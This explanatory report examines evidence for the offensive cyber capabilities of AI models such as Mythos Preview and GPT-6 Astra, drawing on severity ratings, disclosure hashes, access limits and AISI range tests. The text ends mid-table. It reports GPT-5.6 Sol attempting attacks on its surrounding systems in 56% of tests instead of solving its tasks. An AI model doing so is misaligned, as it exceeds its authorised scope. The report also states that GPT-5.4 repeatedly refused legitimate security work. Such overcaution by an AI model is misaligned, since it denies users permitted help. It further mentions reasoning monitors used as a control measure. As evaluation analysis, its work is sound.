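A later and larger comparison fills in some of what the first left open. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had published ratings for 1,868 reports on a public dashboard, with exact agreement in 88.0% of them. That is well inside the April interval. The agreement was much worse, however, for the rating that matters most:

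| Claude's rating | Reports | Security firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The overall figure is high largely because both sides rated many of the same reports "high". The firms downgraded 132 flaws that Claude had rated critical, but 110 of those became high, so most were still serious. They also raised 19 other reports to critical. This left 189 critical flaws, more than a third fewer than Claude's 302.

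In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the contractors' results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have "over a thousand more critical severity vulnerabilities". The November ratings give some reason to treat that number with caution. Those ratings may not represent the unreviewed findings either, since Anthropic still gives priority to severe ones. By early October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

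Maintainers, the people who look after the software, have considered the flaws less serious than the hired firms did. Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Part of the difference arises because projects have their own rules for rating severity, which Anthropic says Claude has no access to when rating a finding. A maintainer may know, for example, that almost nobody uses the affected feature.

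### Sealed evidence

Anthropic could not publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers, but it wanted to prove later that it had already found them. So Carlini and colleagues published fifteen hashes of documents about the flaws. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash, or to write a different document with the same hash.

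Suppose the researcher in the hospital example writes a report on the flaw she found in April and publishes only the report's hash. The supplier repairs the software over the summer, and in August she publishes the report. Anyone can then calculate its hash and compare it with the hash from April. If they match, she had written exactly that text by April.

A matching hash would not show that the flaw was real or serious, or whether a model or a person had found it. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a hashed document could even be empty. Outsiders can judge the flaw and its origin only after the document is public, by reading it and repeating the demonstration on the old version of the software. Until then, the hash mainly prevents the company from inventing or improving its evidence later.

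Of the fifteen documents, two are exploits for web browsers, six concern ways for an ordinary user to gain full control of a machine, and three concern encryption libraries. The other four concern the cloud software, a smartphone's lock screen, a remote crash of an operating system and a logic flaw in the Linux kernel. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once the disclosure process was complete, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For flaws it had reported by April 7, that deadline was August 20 at the latest.

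On July 17, the article still listed all fifteen hashes without their documents. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has released any of the documents since then. Some flaws Anthropic has published elsewhere resemble the April descriptions. The November dashboard includes a way around certificate checks in the encryption library Botan, a flaw in the virtual-machine software Firecracker, and one in FreeBSD that lets an ordinary user gain full control. But Anthropic does not link any of these to the April hashes on the dashboard, and without a document that matches a hash, the resemblance does not confirm that they are the same flaws.

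The dashboard has a separate list of hashes, which Anthropic calls its disclosure ledger and which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a file with fixed fields, including the project, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. When the waiting period ends, anyone can download the file and check it. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April documents, so opening a ledger entry would not let anyone check an April hash, even if both described the same flaw. The ledger also covers only open-source software, so it would not contain a flaw in a commercial smartphone. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

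Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, which stops it from quietly dropping its mistakes. But if it withdraws a finding before publication, outsiders see only the hash and a date and cannot learn what the finding was. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn entries and more than 1,600 duplicates. A withdrawn entry is not always a mistake, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so the hash proves only that the file existed when the entry first became public.

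Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger appeared on May 22. On June 9, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being published. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, because its policy promised publication after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but elsewhere allowed 45 days after a patch and further extensions. Garrity reasonably complained that this made it hard to tell when a document was due. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027.

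### OpenAI's Critical rating

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could no longer rule out that its model Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous actions wherever it worked as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold.

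A model can earn the rating through exploits alone, and OpenAI's published evidence concerns exploits. To qualify this way, OpenAI says a model must develop working zero-day exploits of every severity against many critical systems that are hardened, meaning their owners have switched on extra protections. OpenAI does not define "many", so the rating depends partly on its own judgment.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it tested Astra on 20 more recent serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in making the program run commands the model chose, and it wrote far less text. Using recent flaws makes memorisation less likely but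 doesn't rule it out. However, during this test Astra also found two zero-days in the software and used them in an exploit, which it could not have done from memory.

Security experts then directed tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that escaped the protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. This went further than the exploits in Anthropic's Firefox count, which had no enclosure to escape. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system. OpenAI based its rating on these results and the benchmarks.

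OpenAI measured Astra's ability separately from its safeguards. The published benchmark results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the version that ordinary users get. OpenAI cited other tests to justify a release. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden security work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

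The September announcement leaves out much of what readers need to judge the rating. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system, and it gave no number of attempts, success rate or cost for the tests on them. Withholding the names is reasonable while the flaws have no patch, because they would show attackers where to look. The number of attempts would help attackers much less, and would show whether Astra can produce such exploits routinely or did so once after a long search. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI published no hashes that would let outsiders check its account later.

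It is also unclear how much the experts contributed. The threshold excludes human intervention, but OpenAI summarised its finding as exploits developed "without a person guiding each step", which could allow for some guidance. The threshold also requires many systems, while the announcement describes expert-led tests on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had further results that met both conditions. It left a fuller account of its tests to the system card, a technical document it promised to publish with the model.

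## Why could outsiders not check those reports?

Almost everything in the April and September reports came from the companies that sell the models. Other researchers would normally repeat such tests and publish their results, but in the spring of 2026 hardly anyone could do that for Mythos Preview, partly because access was limited.

### Who could use the model

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) compared how well six public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google find software flaws. The researchers also wanted to include Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but report that their requests were "repeatedly denied as a potential cybersecurity risk". They don't say who or what denied them. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.8, so automatic filters probably blocked those requests, whereas Mythos required Anthropic's permission. The researchers work for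 SuperIntel, a company that has built one model for attack and another for defence, so a developer might well hesitate to help it. Still, the comparison left out Mythos, the model at the centre of the debate.

According to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany and colleagues elsewhere instead commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer runs such tests itself, outsiders can choose the questions without access to the model, but they must trust the developer to run the tests as agreed.

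Several government agencies waited months for access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have Mythos Preview. It had received only a briefing from Anthropic. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it too.

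DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received full access to Mythos around June 10, though without clear guidance from the White House. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* that the agency was reportedly scanning government code with Mythos by early July.

Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said in April that her agency had not been able to test Mythos. *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that the agency had learned how the model worked from conversations with the developers. It is unclear whether the agency has tested Mythos since. Ten days after Plattner's statement, Joachim Nagel, the president of the German central bank, asked for all institutions to get access, according to Reuters'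 *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The European Union waited longest for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported on May 4 that Anthropic had briefed the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the model's abilities and risks. A week later, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not agreed to similar access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission had by then been trying to get access for weeks.

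At the end of May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU body to get it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* noted that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. Then the US export-control directive halted the process. On July 1 the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026), so the June reports that counted ENISA among the organisations with access were premature. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until September, three months after selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's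 most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

A briefing is a poor substitute for a test because the agency hears only what the developer chooses to tell it. CISA, the German agency and the Commission all had briefings in the spring, but none could use them to check whether the April report was right.

The choice of partners also left some kinds of software without anyone qualified to examine them. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, made this point in April. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and the first partners were mostly large companies that make or depend on such software. Mythos is probably weaker on medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks, but an attacker who knows one of those fields well could make up for that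 weakness. Finding out how much would require a tester with the same knowledge, and few such people had access to the model.

### What had to stay secret

Even without the model, outsiders could have examined the flaws it found if Anthropic had published them. But more than 99% were unpatched in April, and attackers could have used descriptions of them to find the flaws. Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained* noted that this made the claims hard to verify independently.

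The few findings that outsiders can examine may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer has 3,000 findings and 1% have patches. Outsiders can examine those 30, but they are the flaws that somebody repaired first. They may be unusually serious, unusually easy to fix, or in projects with active volunteers. The other 2,970 could be better or worse. The hashes Anthropic published in April will not help correct for this until Anthropic releases the documents behind them.

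This secrecy should fade as patches arrive, but until then people may not know about flaws in software they depend on. No European institution could see Mythos's findings about flaws in systems used by European banks and public bodies. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found the flaws.

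Details about government systems may never become public. In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the general who leads the NSA. An anonymous US official then gave a milder account to Finley (2026), reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

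The two accounts differ on whether the AI broke in or only found flaws. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public has only a senator's second-hand summary and an unnamed official's correction. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific and claims less, but outsiders can check neither account.

### A hundred findings out of how many?

Anthropic could have published some of the missing figures without describing any flaws. An essay on Schneier on Security compared the April report to "a highlight reel", and its main example was false alarms. Anthropic had reported how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model's unfiltered output had flagged code that was fine.

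Suppose two models each find 100 real flaws in the same software, and an engineer needs two hours to check each report.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are real | 91% | 1% |
| Time to check everything | 220 hours | 20,200 hours |
| Time per real flaw | 2.2 hours | 202 hours |

One engineer could check Model A's reports in under six weeks but would need almost ten years of full-time work to check Model B's. Both developers could truthfully announce that their model had found 100 flaws. An attacker using Model B would face the same problem, unless the model could also build exploits to show which of its findings were real.

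Dahiya and colleagues measured false alarms in public models. They gave each model 150 short pieces of code, about half of them flawed, and asked whether each piece was flawed. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound pieces. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flawed pieces but also flagged 43% of the sound ones. About 70% of its warnings were correct.

That 70% would be much lower in ordinary software, where most code is sound. If 10 of 1,000 pieces of code were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 9 of the 10. It would also flag 43% of the 990 sound pieces, or about 427, so only 2% of its warnings would be correct. Readers therefore learn little from a false-alarm rate unless they also know how much sound code the model examined.

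These figures don't apply to Mythos Preview, because Dahiya and colleagues asked models to judge isolated pieces of code. Anthropic's model could run the whole program to check whether a suspected flaw was real, and another copy then reviewed its reports. SuperIntel also had a commercial reason to emphasize false alarms, since its defensive model had the fewest in the comparison. Later accounts from users suggest that Mythos did much better, but readers in April had no way of knowing this. Epoch AI found that the network company Cloudflare and the maintainers of the program curl both reported few false positives. It thought this was partly because the model was good at building exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

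Outsiders also could not compare the number of flaws found with the money spent finding them. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws catalogued by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for this work. If an organisation spends ten times as much on searching and finds three times as many flaws, the new model may be no better than the old one. Epoch AI concluded that nobody could yet tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching.

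### Two versions called Mythos Preview

Some outsiders did compare published scores and concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. Since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, Anthropic's caution looked excessive.

Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview that shared a name. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint may be much stronger than an earlier one. Some testers had used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a stronger version in April. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were therefore often right about the version they had in mind.

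Some of the remaining gap did not appear in the scores because several tests were nearly saturated, meaning that models were already close to the highest score they could reach. That maximum may be lower than it looks. Suppose 5 of a test's 40 tasks contain mistakes that make them unsolvable. Two models that each solve 34 tasks are then one short of the maximum, and the test cannot show whether one of them could handle much harder work.

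Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but the best estimate now puts Mythos ahead.

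Public authorities can run into the same difficulty. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. ENISA did not have the newer version, and an insider said the UK's AI Security Institute hadn't received it either, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A careful evaluation may take months, and by then defenders and attackers may be using a different model.

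### When a refusal looks like a failure

Public models are easier to access, but their safeguards interfere with measuring them. In tests by Dahiya and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. They also built a procedure that guided models step by step through a security test, but had to exclude GPT-5.4 from the complete runs because it kept stopping partway.

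Suppose a model refuses two of five tasks and solves two of the other three. A tester who counts refusals as failures reports a score of 40%. A tester who leaves them out reports 67%, but this could be too high because the model may have refused the hardest tasks. Neither score shows what the model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, or for one of the developer's employees using it without them.

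The problem was worse with Fable 5 because an older model answered the blocked requests. But outsiders did test the safeguards. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* relays Anthropic's account that the US government, the UK institute and private firms helped attack them for thousands of hours before launch. Such tests can measure how hard the filters are to bypass, but not how dangerous the model is without them.

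### Did Anthropic gain from sounding dangerous?

Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. The company sells AI models to security teams and profits from a reputation for having the strongest one, so calling a model too good at hacking to sell is a form of advertising. The cost of running the model also gave Anthropic a reason to hold it back that was unrelated to the danger.

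In June more than 100 security experts and executives made a milder version of this criticism in a letter to the US government about the export-control directive. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press story that included Warner's remark. Many of them said they regularly used other models for security work. Some signatories came from Nvidia, a Glasswing partner, so at least one company with access was represented. But the letter asked the government to lift its restrictions, so the signatories had a strong reason to make the models sound less exceptional.

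The best reply to the charge of marketing is that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could have exposed an empty claim. Microsoft, Apple and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, have large security teams and were searching their own code. The NSA and the UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. If it had found nothing of value, all of them would have had to keep quiet to hide that. Instead, Epoch AI collected favourable accounts from Mozilla, Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Palo Alto Networks.

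This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic made up the ability, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic did not exaggerate it. Partners received credits and early access from Anthropic and chose what to publish, and a partner that found little had less to announce. Palo Alto Networks praised OpenAI's models in the same terms, so its account is better evidence that AI had become very good at this work than that Mythos was exceptional. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just "hype". It was confident of this for building exploits but much less so for finding flaws, where earlier models had already been strong.

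Anthropic's critics had interests too. An essay on Schneier on Security cited the security company AISLE, which had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models and sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Not everyone who criticised the evidence accused Anthropic of bad faith. The essay called the decision to withhold the model "evidence of seriousness" but objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first.

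### What a developer could publish safely

The need to keep unpatched flaws secret justifies only some of the gaps in the developers' reports. A gap is justified on these grounds if the missing information would help an attacker find or use a particular flaw.

| What outsiders want to know | Safe to publish before a patch? |
|---|---|
| Which program has the flaw, and where | No. It tells attackers where to search. |
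| The exploit | No. Attackers could use it directly. |
| Number of attempts, successes and total cost | Usually. A total for many programs points to none of them. |
| Number of reports rejected as false, and at which stage | Yes. |
| Which checkpoint the developer tested, and with which safeguards | Yes. |
| Whether human reviewers saw the model's rating first | Yes. |
| How many flaws the model missed | The developer doesn't know either. |

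Anthropic has already shown that some of this is possible. In April it gave the approximate number and cost of its runs on OpenBSD, and by November its dashboard compared the model's severity ratings with those of human reviewers. OpenAI published no such numbers for its browser and operating-system tests. Attackers might learn from a success rate that such a search is worth paying for, but OpenAI had already announced that itself.

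With these figures, outsiders could have worked out how much labour each finding took and avoided comparing the wrong versions, but they could not have confirmed that the figures were correct. A developer can miscount or choose a flattering way to count, and outsiders need the model itself or the full records of its runs to catch that.

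## What did evaluators with access find?

Some outside groups had access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that had probed Fable 5's safeguards, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and several other models later in the year. The security company XBOW also tested Mythos Preview, and another company, Irregular, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three were more open than the developers about what the models failed to do.

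### How AISI tests a model

AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has made its exercises harder as the models improved. Most of the exercises are capture-the-flag tasks. AISI prepares a system with a weakness and hides a short string of characters, the flag, behind that weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness, then return the flag. The tasks have four difficulty levels, the highest of which is "expert".

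A capture-the-flag task tests one or two skills, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must complete a whole attack. The security company SpecterOps designs and builds them (*Cyber Ranges for AI*). One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network, with about 20 computers in four separate areas. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to complete 32 steps, finding weaknesses, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system.

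Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write and roughly determines what the attempt can cost. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for a range. A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so AISI repeats each test, usually five times for a task and ten times for a range.

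### Mythos Preview in April

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert tasks 73% of the time. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of its 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck among the range's ordinary computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

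AISI found that the model was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with more. But the ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no security team and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

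### Three in ten and six in ten

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three successes in ten attempts in April to six in ten in May could easily be due to chance. If a model's true chance of completing the range were 45% per attempt, then in ten attempts it would succeed three times or fewer about 27% of the time, and six times or more about 26% of the time.

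The Wilson method gives a range of true success rates that fit each result. For a model that succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the limits of the 95% range are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10 this becomes (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it is (0.6 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Any true rate between 31% and 60% fits both results.

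Overlapping ranges do not rule out a real difference between the checkpoints, so a direct comparison is useful. Together the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would have had six or more of those nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. That is too often to rule out luck, so the pass counts on The Last Ones do not establish that the model improved.

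The Cooling Tower results add some evidence. AISI did not say how many attempts the April version made there. If it also made ten, and the two versions were equally capable, all three successes would go to the newer version by chance about 11% of the time. For both ranges combined, results this favourable to the newer version would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time. The newer version was therefore probably better, although this depends on the assumed ten attempts.

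The average number of steps shows how far a model typically got, which a pass count leaves out. A model that fails at step 30 and one that fails at step 3 both score zero passes, but the first came much closer to taking over the network. The average helps to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, because three passes against none would be only moderately strong evidence by itself.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three attempts in which it completed the range. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. One possible explanation is that the range has a difficult stretch in the middle, and that a model which gets past it can usually finish. The steps also differ in difficulty, so 22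 steps do not represent 22/32 of the work.

### Was Mythos Preview better than GPT-5.5?

AISI's tests did not clearly separate Mythos Preview from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Today, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the gap was within the margin of error. Both models scored far above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). It is unclear why Mythos Preview scored lower here than the 73% AISI had published earlier in April.

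GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the first results and 3 of 10 in AISI's May report. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, but the calculation for 3 and 6 successes also applies here. The models differ more clearly on Cooling Tower, which Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had not completed.

XBOW, a company that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had ten experts test how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Mythos Preview also found flaws in one of Chrome's protective layers, where earlier models had produced only false positives.

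In XBOW's comparison, Mythos Preview found about 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found about 88%. The gap looks larger when measured as flaws found for every one missed, because Mythos Preview's ratio of about 11 is almost 50% higher than GPT-5.5's 7.5. A defender would find only a few more flaws with Mythos Preview, though those few might be the ones that matter.

The extra accuracy was also expensive. XBOW found that running GPT-5.5 for longer often gave equal or better results for less money, and it recommended using several models together. An attacker with a limited budget could do the same, so restricting the most accurate model may not stop attackers from getting comparable results.

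Mythos Preview was best at reading code, but losing access to a running system hurt its results more than losing the source code. Many flaws come from how an organisation sets up its software, or from combining parts that are safe separately, and a model cannot see these flaws in the code. XBOW also rated the model's judgement lower than its ability to find flaws. For example, when the model had to decide whether a command was safe to run, its answers could be technically right but wrong in practice.

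The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does work similar to AISI's, was reportedly also testing Mythos Preview in April. It is unconfirmed whether CAISI has published scores for Mythos Preview or Astra that outsiders could use to check AISI's results.

### How quickly the ability is growing

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving. It records how long each of its narrower tasks takes a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

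In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the faster rate would make the tasks models can complete almost six times as long, rather than almost three times. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded even the faster trend, but it could not tell whether they had started a new trend or were a single jump.

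AISI couldn't measure the jump well because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older models' results. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. AISI couldn't use these results to distinguish a model that can handle 20-hour tasks from one that can handle 200-hour tasks.

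The human times are uncertain too, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview also depends on only a few models, although leaving out any one of them only changes the doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures models on ordinary programming tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. There is good evidence that progress has been fast, but the exact rate is much less certain. Doubling the task length also doesn't mean that a model can do twice as much damage, because these tasks include no defended networks.

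### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its security design. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate areas for office computers, management systems and research, and many standard protections, including software on each machine that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a way through for the models to find.

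The model's goal was to gain administrator control of the research area. AISI told it the goal and nothing else. On December 1, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute announced that both Astra models had succeeded in every run they completed:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
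| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building it, and does not show how long human attackers would have taken.

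Luck is a much less likely explanation here than it was in May. By the Wilson method, 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 76% or more. The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed ideas about how the protected systems might fail, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that these models' progress changes the risks for every organisation.

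AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An ordinary customer would meet refusals and monitoring, and OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts that it considers risky. The results therefore apply to someone who has bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model, or to the model acting without permission inside OpenAI.

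A setup mistake also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI compared them to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

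Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits from AISI's technical report. The range had no security team or AI system responding to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked any patches issued since the beginning of September, so by the November test they were at least ten weeks behind, like those of an organisation that patches slowly. The missing patches might have closed some of the routes the models used.

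The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. This could have made the attack easier or harder, since a small network has fewer places for a mistake but also less for an intruder to search.

Other choices may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker, and a person who steps in when the model gets stuck might achieve more than either could alone. Better supporting software or a larger budget could also have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it lacks the ability, since it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range only weeks after AISI had reported the earlier version's failure, which is a good reason for this caution.

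### What does "hardened" mean?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September because the model could build exploits for hardened systems. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test it, seemed to contradict this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluding that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices in which nobody has planted a flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days during the test. One let an attacker run commands on a widely used type of database server if they could reach it over a network. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read.

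Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, which Irregular calls Elite. The results in the other categories suggest some caution about these labels:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
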